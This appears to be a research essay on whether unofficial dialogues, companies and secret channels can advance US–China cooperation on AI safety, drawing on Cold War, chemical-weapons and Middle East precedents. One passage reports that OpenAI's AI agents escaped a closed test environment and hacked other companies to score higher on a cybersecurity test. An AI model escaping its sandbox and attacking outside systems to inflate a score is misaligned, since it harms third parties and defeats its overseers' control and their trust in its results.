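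Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether joint research would advance AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a rival a chance to do damage. They applied these questions to four kinds of work and judged that verification methods and written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, would be easier to share than computing facilities or tests of models.

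Verification is well suited to international cooperation because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. If a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, a good method can confirm or refute the figure without showing anyone how to train a better model. But a country that helps design the method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. IDAIS scientists also proposed work on verification at a meeting in Venice. If that work succeeded, it would weaken R Street's case against limits on AI, which depends on nobody being able to check whether they are being followed.

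There is a precedent for sharing a safety device with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were much like the ones Brennan had sketched at Pugwash, and were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves. Few methods of making AI safer are as easy to separate from the system they protect.

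Bucknall and 21 colleagues reached their conclusions by argument, without an experiment or a survey, and several of them organise or attend dialogues. They also disagree with Guest and Williams about testing. Guest and Williams would share some tests, while Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is more difficult across the whole field, though they don't rule it out.

### Did the dialogues lead to official talks?

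A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit. The subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to become comfortable recommending it to their leaders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly says that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks of May 2024.

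The evidence for both claims is thin. The participant was anonymous and was describing the value of their own work. MacCarthy and Schonander don't explain how the dialogue helped, and they describe the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) says the subject was AI risk and safety, and it lists no defence officials on either side. It traces the talks to the 2023 summit and doesn't mention unofficial dialogues, though officials probably wouldn't have credited a think tank.

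Biden and Xi had many other reasons to discuss AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year before they met. Both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England about two weeks earlier. Henry Kissinger had talked to Xi about AI that year, as a private citizen with access few scholars have. The dialogues may have made it easier for officials to write a proposal, but the presidents would quite likely have discussed AI without them.

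Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, told Brookings that the official meeting in Geneva was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", with the two sides expecting different agendas. By then his own dialogue had been running for more than four years. If the dialogues had prepared the talks more fully, each delegation should at least have known what the other wanted to discuss. Hass blames the lack of diplomatic groundwork, which was the governments' job, but his account also implies that unofficial meetings had not made up for it.

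The case for influence is somewhat stronger in 2026, because official developments followed the unofficial proposals and covered similar subjects. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates called for official talks on AI safety, focused on compatible testing methods, and wanted to link their own work to official talks the following year. Two months later INHR proposed official contacts on AI safety. In 2026 the governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent expected them to exchange testing methods.

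Officials may also have thought of these things themselves, since governments have used emergency lines since the Cold War. MacCarthy and Schonander think another cause was Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Claude Mythos model over security concerns, which changed the Trump administration's attitude. Singer (2026), who convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, argued in May that conditions for official talks were much better than in 2024. The unofficial dialogues had continued throughout, so they cannot alone explain why the governments were more ready in 2026.

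People close to the dialogues did not offer governments a single agreed plan either. Paul Triolo, a delegate to the digital economy dialogue, hoped the official talks could create a way to manage crises and define red lines. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called that too ambitious for the next phase. The governments later agreed on an incident channel but no red lines, so each was partly right. After the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian still suggested that officials begin by defining major risks and loss of control, although Brookings and Tsinghua had already published three reports on terminology. There is little sign that officials had used those reports by then, though they may yet do so.

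Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes raise another objection to dialogue, that they have to make concessions to China just to get it to talk. This applies mostly to official meetings, but unofficial participants can recommend concessions too. The digital economy delegates asked both countries to replace broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for harmless uses, and asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese AI researchers to get visas. Several delegates came from companies or trade groups, and some of their employers might have gained from easier trade. But Washington was free to ignore the recommendation on chips, and a year later it tightened its controls again.

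## Companies, scientists and others who cannot commit a state

People who cannot commit a government may still have something governments need. Some have knowledge, such as how to tell an earthquake from a bomb. Others control the technology or have a constituency, meaning people they can persuade to vote, give money or work differently.

A think tank or university scholar usually has only knowledge to offer, but that can be enough when governments already have a problem they want to solve. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written a book on uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, at a workshop in Washington. He suggested that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) recounts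 that the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors for twenty years. Neff controlled no uranium, but his proposal addressed an existing risk that desperate nuclear workers would sell the material on the black market as the Soviet economy collapsed.

An AI company has both knowledge of its systems and control over them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not need government permission to pause. But it could not promise that its competitors would pause too, or that the US government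 would ease its chip controls if Chinese companies paused. An AI company also doesn't have much of a constituency, since people buy its products without agreeing with its politics.

### Seismometers at the test sites

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda and said nobody could verify a test ban. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought seismometers near the test sites could verify one. In his first attempt, described in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (Cochran, 2026), he drafted identical letters in January 1986 asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists install the instruments in both countries. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing, and that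 ended the plan.

Other American scientists then helped him reach Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev. Cochran presented his proposal in Moscow on 22 May, and on 28 May Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement. The two organisations would set up three stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the organisation's own first-year costs at $2.4 million.

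NRDC was private, but the Academy was part of the Soviet state, so Velikhov needed permission. Cochran told American physicists in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea before signing. In 2026, Cochran said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. The two accounts may both be right, because when the American seismologists reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go to the test site. Cochran got around this by agreeing in writing that the project did not need to record nuclear tests.

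The team opened its first station on 9 July. The same day, the Communist Party's Central Committee instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the agreement, according to the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986). A private American group had obtained a Soviet government commitment within six weeks, though it could offer none from its own government.

The three Kazakh stations stood about 200 kilometres from the test site, and NRDC expected their permanent instruments to detect explosions there as small as a few tons. But after the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military officer came to shut down and seal the instruments before each test. By April they had been off for about half the time since testing resumed. Cochran argued, reasonably, that this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that scientists could detect secret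 tests, and the Soviets now had to warn NRDC of each test by ordering the stations to shut down.

The American government was less helpful. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the sites in Nevada and California only if they came as official representatives, watched a nuclear test and saw a demonstration of an American device for measuring explosions. The seismologists refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort* (1986) quotes a State Department spokesman who said that nuclear testing "can only be resolved in a government-to-government context". The seismologists were allowed seven days in the country. Because they couldn't visit the sites, they chose where to put the stations by studying slides, maps and rock samples in California.

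On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC reported that its project had led some moderate members to think Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Paine, who worked on the measure as a congressional aide, says in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban. But Congress dropped the measure days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland, and did not pass a law halting American testing until 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and France had stopped testing, so the project probably deserves little credit for that law.

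The stations were more clearly useful in a dispute over Soviet compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from its seismic waves, using a formula based mostly on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal elsewhere. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons. If the error were as large for Kazakhstan, a legal 40-kiloton test would look like a 150-kiloton one. American officials knew they had to correct for this, but the size of the correction was in dispute. The seismologists in Kazakhstan could record American tests in Nevada and measure how much the waves weakened on the way. Their early results were consistent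 with Soviet compliance.

van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a test ban was never verification. Several American administrations wanted to keep testing, and used doubts about verification as a reason. Paine had joined NRDC by the time he wrote this, but the conclusion does his employer few favours, because it implies that even a perfect demonstration could only have removed an excuse. Cochran had hoped for roughly that. He wanted "to call the bluff of both parties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

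In 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in an official experiment. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Mikhailov, the leader of the Soviet technical delegation, who thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Mikhailov had sat silently through the 1986 Moscow workshop where Cochran presented his proposal, and he listened to Neff in 1991.

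### Chemical companies and their inspectors

The chemical industry could offer more than NRDC, because it owned the factories that inspectors would need to enter. Governments could not enforce a ban on chemical weapons without checking ordinary factories, because ballpoint pen ink contains a solvent that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains why American chemical companies came to support a treaty banning chemical weapons. After the First World War, in which some had made poison gas, they successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying a ban on its use. The outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced them that such work damaged their reputation. By 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a treaty, the industry had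 stopped making chemical weapons. It also wanted to help write the inspection rules rather than have diplomats impose them.

Unofficial meetings gave chemical companies early contact with the negotiators. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes Pugwash workshops, held from 1974, where negotiators and industry experts discussed questions not yet ready for official talks. Some workshops included visits to chemical plants. In 1989 diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity at a conference in Canberra, and an industry group then began meeting the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

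The negotiators had planned to inspect plants that handled certain dangerous chemicals. Most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the companies proposed opening to random inspection any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have made it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory, and would also have spread the burden of inspection to the companies' foreign competitors. Negotiators accepted part of the idea. The US government liked it at first, then narrowed it to keep inspectors out of sensitive military sites. Some developing countries wanted to protect their young industries.

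The companies also tested the rules. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), reports that the manufacturers' association ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants to see whether the safeguards for trade secrets worked. The working group was campaigning for ratification and had good reason to call the trials a success, but only someone with a factory could have run them. An AI company could similarly let outsiders try a verification method in one of its data centres, then ask them what they had learned beyond what the method was meant to reveal.

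The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, binds governments and not companies, so each country had to pass a law to make its own companies comply. AI companies would be in a harder position than chemical companies were, because the models that worry governments are also their main product.

### Promises, letters and a public exchange

A company negotiates when it offers to change its own conduct if others change theirs, and lobbies when it asks a government to use its power. AI companies have done some of both since 2024, and have also made promises that fit neither description.

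At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their methods for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. The Chinese developer Zhipu joined American competitors in making these promises, although China did not sign the governments' own statement, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Beijing probably didn't object to Zhipu's decision, but its silence did not commit the Chinese government to anything. The companies had not struck a bargain with each other either, because each chose its own limits and no promise depended on another company's.

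Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two leading American developers had thus made promises to foreign governments that their own government had not made, while remaining free to decide when testing was appropriate.

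AI company employees lobbied the US government through the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They asked it to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

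Most people who signed the letter could not commit even their own employers. The signers did, however, include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies then endorsed the letter. Their endorsement gave the letter more weight in Washington, but the companies still left it to the government to act next.

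OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to negotiating a few months later. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested measure, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, then

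$$\text{perplexity}=\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity would be the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. A better model would score lower. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because anyone with the same text and access to the model's probabilities could calculate the same number. R Street had complained that a model's size, by contrast, is a poor guide to its abilities.

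Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could train a model to predict the test text badly while keeping its useful skills. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. This training can make a model much better at programming without improving its ability to predict text.

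Each company controlled what it was discussing, and Anthropic provided figures the other could use, but they had agreed on nothing by early December. Both were also American, so an agreement would have left Zhipu and every other Chinese developer free to continue.

### What the law allows

The Logan Act, which looks like the most serious legal risk for Americans in such talks, has produced only two indictments since 1799, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. The 1803 indictment was against a Kentucky farmer who had argued in a newspaper for a separate western nation allied with France.

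A scientist has more reason to fear losing a grant than being prosecuted under the Logan Act. NRDC's agreement came fairly close to what the act forbids, since private Americans were dealing with part of the Soviet state on a matter in dispute between the two governments. DeWind and Cochran had protected themselves by briefing the State Department before they left. The deputy secretary replied with a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip, and they took it as permission to go. The administration later used visas to obstruct the project. Charles Archambeau, the seismologist who had recruited the American team, lost half the federal funding for his unrelated research, according to *Environmental Ethics*.

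Under American export rules, telling a foreigner about controlled technology counts as an export even if both people are in California. The rules exempt published information and most basic research, so engineers can usually discuss a published safety test, but they may need a licence to explain an unpublished method of making chips. Licensing times vary. NRDC got its licence to ship seismometers in little more than a week, with help from DeWind's contacts in the administration. The Office of Technology Assessment found that licensing some foreign inspectors to enter an American chemical plant could take six months, so Congress would have to write an exception into law.

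Competition law is a particular problem for companies that want to slow down together. American and European law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a promise by several AI companies to delay their best models might count as such an agreement. They could argue that the delay protects the public, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because, they said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. American law does let competitors petition the government together, so companies that would rather negotiate with each other have a legal reason to lobby instead.

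Chinese participants risk more. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people in sensitive posts to get approval before travelling abroad and restricts them for a time after they leave. The counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could include much AI research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. An American engineer can ask a company lawyer what is safe to say, but a Chinese engineer may not find a reliable answer, and an organiser who presses for one could put the engineer in danger.

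### Self-interest, mandates and foreign influence

Critics suspected that the chemical industry supported the treaty for commercial reasons. At a hearing in April 1997, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, made the head of the manufacturers' association admit that the association had backed a bill to loosen export controls. He replied that the association had not sought to remove controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

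The industry's interests also affected its view of inspections. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations for a 2008 review of the treaty, claimed that the industry had given "full and unconditional support" and maintained that routine inspections were meant to build confidence, not to catch violators. The Office of Technology Assessment had listed detecting violations among the main purposes of the inspection system, and had described the industry's support as conditional on careful procedures.

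AI companies invite the same suspicion. Willison notes that shortly before the employees' letter appeared, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also help Anthropic against cheaper competitors.

A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be sound. The random inspections proposed in 1991 suited Western companies and would also have made cheating harder. Governments could accept the useful part because they had their own chemists and knew what they wanted to protect. They are less able to do this with AI, because officials often depend on the companies to tell them what a model can do.

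The State Department complained that NRDC had no mandate. Reagan had won two elections and opposed a test ban, yet a private group had made an arrangement with his main adversary that helped his opponents in Congress. NRDC answered that it was an "honest broker", consulted officials often and was willing to hand the project over to the government. A better defence is that the administration's own experts could check the seismometer data, so nobody had to trust NRDC's judgement about the treaty. An AI company can use the same defence for publishing a new test, but not for telling foreign officials what Washington would accept, because they would have to trust the company's judgement.

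The charge of foreign influence had some basis. The same Party resolution that backed the seismic project ordered the propaganda department to promote it, with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. Cochran says Velikhov was using the Americans to advertise Gorbachev's policy of openness. Before the work began, one seismologist told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but that he could still do valuable experiments. He was right about both. Propaganda could not change what the instruments recorded, although the Soviet military could decide when to switch them off.

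Velikhov also took American visitors, including three members of Congress, to a radar in Siberia that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. They found that it was built to give early warning of missiles, not to direct a defense against them, which suited Moscow. But the hosts could not control what the visit led to, even though they had chosen what to show. The treaty did not allow such a radar at that location, and two years later the Soviet government admitted this and began tearing it down.

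Joint work can also help the other country's intelligence services. Cochran acknowledged that the Soviets could use the project's methods to improve their estimates of American nuclear tests. The Americans gained the same advantage. The seismologists knew no secrets about bombs, but an engineer from a leading AI company would know the kind of secrets a rival wants to learn.

Founders Pledge wants to keep all non-public information out of unofficial dialogues, and suggests questioning participants soon after each meeting to catch attempts at disinformation. This could also reveal spying. If three engineers from one company compare notes that evening and find that different Chinese delegates asked each of them about the same training method, they will know that somebody in Beijing wants information about it.

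## Secret talks and political deniability

Participants in unofficial dialogues usually hide only who said what. Governments that negotiate in secret may also hide what they discuss, whom they sent, and even that they are talking.

| What is secret | Hidden from | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| That talks exist | The public, hard-liners in both countries, allies, and sometimes a government's own negotiators | Leaders who have publicly refused to deal with the other side |
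| Who takes part | Opponents and employers at home, and foreign spies | Participants who risk their jobs or safety by attending |
| What is said | The press, lobbies and legislatures | Negotiators who need to trade one concession for another |
| Who said what | The speaker's superiors, and anyone who would reject an idea because of its source | The speaker, and a government that wants its rival to adopt its idea |

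People can also know about a meeting without knowing its purpose. In the 1980s and 1990s, people in Northern Ireland knew about some of the conversations between Gerry Adams, who led the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and John Hume, a moderate politician. They did not know that Hume and Irish officials were passing messages between Adams and the British government (Pruitt, 2008, *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*).

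Negotiators often want to get away from their own colleagues more than from anyone else. *Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) lists a negotiator's team, cabinet and bureaucracy among the audiences that can prevent an agreement. In a full delegation, almost any concession hurts an office represented at the table. Pruitt describes a deadlocked negotiation between NASA and a contractor in which one negotiator from each side went out for coffee, ended up in an office and agreed on a figure.

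### Why leaders make threats and concessions in private

If a president threatens a rival on television and then does nothing, voters may punish her for bluffing. Political scientists call this an audience cost. It makes a public threat more believable, because a bluffing leader would be less willing to risk it. But it also makes the threat hard to back down from, and the rival leader can't give in without their own public seeing it.

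A private threat is less believable, so one might expect it to fail. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, used a model of crisis bargaining to show that it can work just as well, because secrecy protects a leader who gives in. Suppose one government tells another to stop a dangerous AI project or face sanctions. Stopping would cost the second government 4 points, and another 3 if the public saw it back down. Resisting would cost 10 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the government should give in when

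$$10p>4+3,\quad p>0.7\quad\text{(public threat)}$$

$$10p>4,\quad p>0.4\quad\text{(private threat)}$$

A public threat with an 80% chance of being real would therefore succeed, as would a private threat with only a 50% chance.

Kurizaki's example is an old dispute over Alaska's boundary. A better-known one is the Cuban missile crisis, which ended partly because Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both governments kept quiet about the promise, so Kennedy could present the outcome as a Soviet retreat. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev, who could not tell his critics what he had obtained.

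Private threats also have some credibility. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that even a private threat may damage the whole relationship between two countries, which gives a government a reason not to bluff. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), which used a survey experiment with American citizens, found that both kinds of threat signalled resolve, public ones slightly more. This result fits the theory, though citizens judging an imaginary crisis may not think like foreign ministers.

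### Proposals that nobody has to own

Political deniability is a government's ability to credibly disown a contact or a proposal. According to Pruitt, leaders whose secret talks become public can say that the reports are wrong, that the meeting was about something harmless, or that the people who attended had no authority. The last claim is plausible if the attendee was a professor, but much less so if it was a deputy foreign minister.

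Deniability lets a government test a proposal without committing to it, but it also makes the proposal less credible, because the other side knows the government can withdraw it without consequence. Wanis-St. John likewise observes in *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy* that the secrecy that frees negotiators from official positions leaves their statements with little binding force. If a government wants its rival to rely on an offer, it must eventually make that offer through a representative it can't disown.

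The Oslo talks between Israel and the PLO began in secret on 20 January 1993, when two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met three PLO officials in a small Norwegian town. *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (Waage, 2005) reports that Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, told his superiors only after this first round. According to Time, Pundak described Beilin's instructions as a "very long leash" that let the two men explore anything as long as they reported back at every stage. Neither side wanted to admit to the meetings, because contact would have looked like acceptance of the other (The National, 2023).

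The ground rules for the Norwegian talks required total secrecy, allowed either side to withdraw any position and banned long arguments about past wrongs. Israeli and Palestinian delegations were also holding official talks in Washington. Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister, said the delegates in Washington seemed to spend nearly all their time blaming each other, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of their waking hours negotiating. Egeland had supported the Norwegian talks, so he was partly promoting them. But the secret channel was harder to interrupt. After Israel deported 415 Hamas activists in December 1992, the Palestinians stayed away from Washington until April, while the Norwegian meetings began in January and continued throughout.

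By March the two sides had a draft. It proposed that Israel leave Gaza, which would come under a temporary foreign or United Nations trusteeship. Outside arbitrators would settle disputes, and the area of Palestinian self-rule might include East Jerusalem. The PLO's negotiators did not know whether Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, or its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, had heard of the talks. In May they threatened to leave unless Israel sent officials.

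Israel then sent the head of its foreign ministry, and later a lawyer, Yoel Singer, who rewrote the draft and removed the arbitrators, the trusteeship and East Jerusalem. In July the PLO answered with 26 demands, and the talks nearly collapsed. The academics had saved time by finding out that the PLO would accept limited self-rule first and leave the hardest questions for later, but the officials still had to renegotiate most of the terms.

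The two sides reached agreement after 12 rounds, five of them with only the academics on the Israeli side. Secrecy was only part of the reason, because Israelis and PLO officials had been meeting secretly since 1985 without result. Waage thinks the ground rules mattered less than the flexibility of the PLO's negotiators, whose leader, Yasser Arafat, could concede whatever he chose.

Pruitt warns that heavy reliance on secret talks can produce agreements with too narrow a base of support. Israeli and Palestinian leaders kept using back channels from 1994 to 1996, and people on both sides condemned them for conceding too much, according to the Program on Negotiation's *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*. Wanis-St. John concludes that such channels can bring early breakthroughs but later damage a peace process, because the opponents whom leaders avoided remain. But disputes over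 Jerusalem and the Palestinian refugees would have divided the two societies no matter how their leaders had negotiated.

### What Kissinger's negotiators did not know

By early 1971, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union had been deadlocked for over a year. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first, while President Nixon also wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. On 9 January Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, secretly proposed to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the two countries link a treaty on defences to a freeze on new land-based missiles. Nixon announced the breakthrough on television on 20 May.

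Until the day before, Nixon and Kissinger had hidden the channel from the secretary of state, the secretary of defence and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, drew on Nixon's secret tape recordings to explain why. The two men feared leaks and thought their officials would settle for too little. Nixon also wanted the credit for himself.

Early that May, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, described to Smith terms that closely resembled Kissinger's secret proposal, and did so again in a five-hour conversation on a boat. Smith had never heard of these terms, so he reported them as a new Soviet offer. Kissinger could not tell Smith where the idea came from or ignore what everyone else in Washington took for a formal proposal. He telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May and warned of "total confusion", according to the transcript in the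 U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything, and said Semenov could talk for five hours and then "he will say he said nothing".

The rush also left gaps in the agreement. Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to say that the two governments would conclude both agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin replied that this was already implied, and that asking Moscow again would cause delay. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in memoranda. Within days the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the freeze only after it and the Americans had fully negotiated the treaty on defences. The two sides had also left open which offensive weapons the freeze would cover.

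When Smith learned of the deal, Kissinger explained that the two governments should commit themselves before agreeing on "all the 'legalities'", according to Smith's notes in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Smith expected America's NATO allies to dislike the procedure and suggested warning Britain and Japan. A message published by the department shows that when Kissinger later asked for advice on limiting submarine missiles, Smith sent what he could in the "short time" allowed. The department's historians write that the two men's exchanges were often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

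In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the channel with the SALT breakthrough, an agreement on Berlin and Nixon's visit to Moscow. The channel clearly broke the deadlock in little more than four months. But the final SALT agreements took another year, and Smith's delegation had to work out most of the details. Kissinger could have told Smith about the talks while keeping them from the press and Congress, and Smith would have seen at once that the order of the two agreements was unclear.

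### The Oman channel

The United States held secret nuclear talks with Iran while also negotiating openly with it alongside Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Washington Times (2013) reports that neither these partners nor Israel knew about the secret talks. NPR reported in 2015 that William Burns, the American deputy secretary of state, flew to the talks in unmarked government planes and used back entrances.

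In *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, Eizenstat traces the channel between the United States and Iran to Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who had helped to free three American hikers from an Iranian prison. A first low-level meeting in Oman in July 2012 failed because Iran insisted on a right to enrich uranium. In March 2013 Burns told the Iranians that the United States could accept some enrichment. American officials had resisted this concession for years, and Israel's prime minister and many senators would have attacked the offer if Obama had made it openly. The Iranian delegate still answered harshly, objecting that talk of carrots and sticks treated Iranians as donkeys.

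That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on settling the dispute. By October the two sides had a draft. Burns (2016), in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*, thinks publicity would have made progress extremely difficult or impossible, but also recalls that before the election the Iranians were authorized only to explore. The talks were as secret in March as in October, so secrecy may have been necessary but did not produce the draft by itself.

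American and Iranian experts had been meeting unofficially since 2002, and supporters of that dialogue say it helped prepare the secret talks. Each side may have learned something about the other's limits. But the United States changed its position on enrichment mainly because sanctions had not stopped Iran's programme and Obama did not want a war.

When the Americans told their partners about the draft, the partners were annoyed at having been shut out. They rewrote it on harsher terms, which upset the Iranian foreign minister, but the governments signed an interim agreement on 24 November 2013. American officials confirmed the channel's existence that weekend in Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013). The longer agreement of 2015 took more than another year and a half of openly acknowledged negotiations, for which both governments brought in senior scientists. Ernest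 Moniz and Ali Salehi had each studied or worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In Oman the Iranians had asked whether Obama could lift sanctions when Congress controlled many of them. Burns promised that the United States would keep its word "scrupulously". In 2016 he said that it would make no sense for a new president to abandon the agreement, but President Trump abandoned it in 2018. Secrecy was probably not the reason, since Congress and the public had argued over the full text for months in 2015. But Burns could not use a secret channel to commit the next president to anything.

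### The leaked calls of 2025

Bloomberg's *Witkoff advised Russia on how to pitch Ukraine plan to Trump* (25 November 2025) revealed recordings of two phone calls about ending the war in Ukraine. In the first, on 14 October, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser, that Putin should congratulate Trump on the ceasefire in Gaza and call him before Ukraine's president visited Washington that week. Putin did both. Witkoff also said that peace would take "Donetsk and maybe a land swap somewhere", which he could hardly have said in public while Ukraine refused to give up the territory.

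Witkoff's talks with the Russians were already public knowledge. The leak revealed what he had said, and the second recording, from 29 October, revealed an attempt to hide who had written a proposal. In that call another Russian envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, suggested to Ushakov that they give the Americans a paper informally and let them present it as their own. Ushakov worried that the Americans would change it and then claim that Russia had agreed. "They might twist it later," he said, in the translation quoted by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2025). Hiding who wrote a proposal can make it easier to accept, but it also creates the risk that Ushakov described.

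Washington's 28-point peace plan had become public a few days before the leak. It is unclear how much of it came from the Russian paper, though Meduza cites a Reuters report that the plan was based on proposals from Moscow. A Republican senator said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told legislators that the plan was not American. Rubio denied this and said the United States had written it with input from Russia and Ukraine. It was much harder to persuade Ukraine and Congress to accept a plan that looked Russian.

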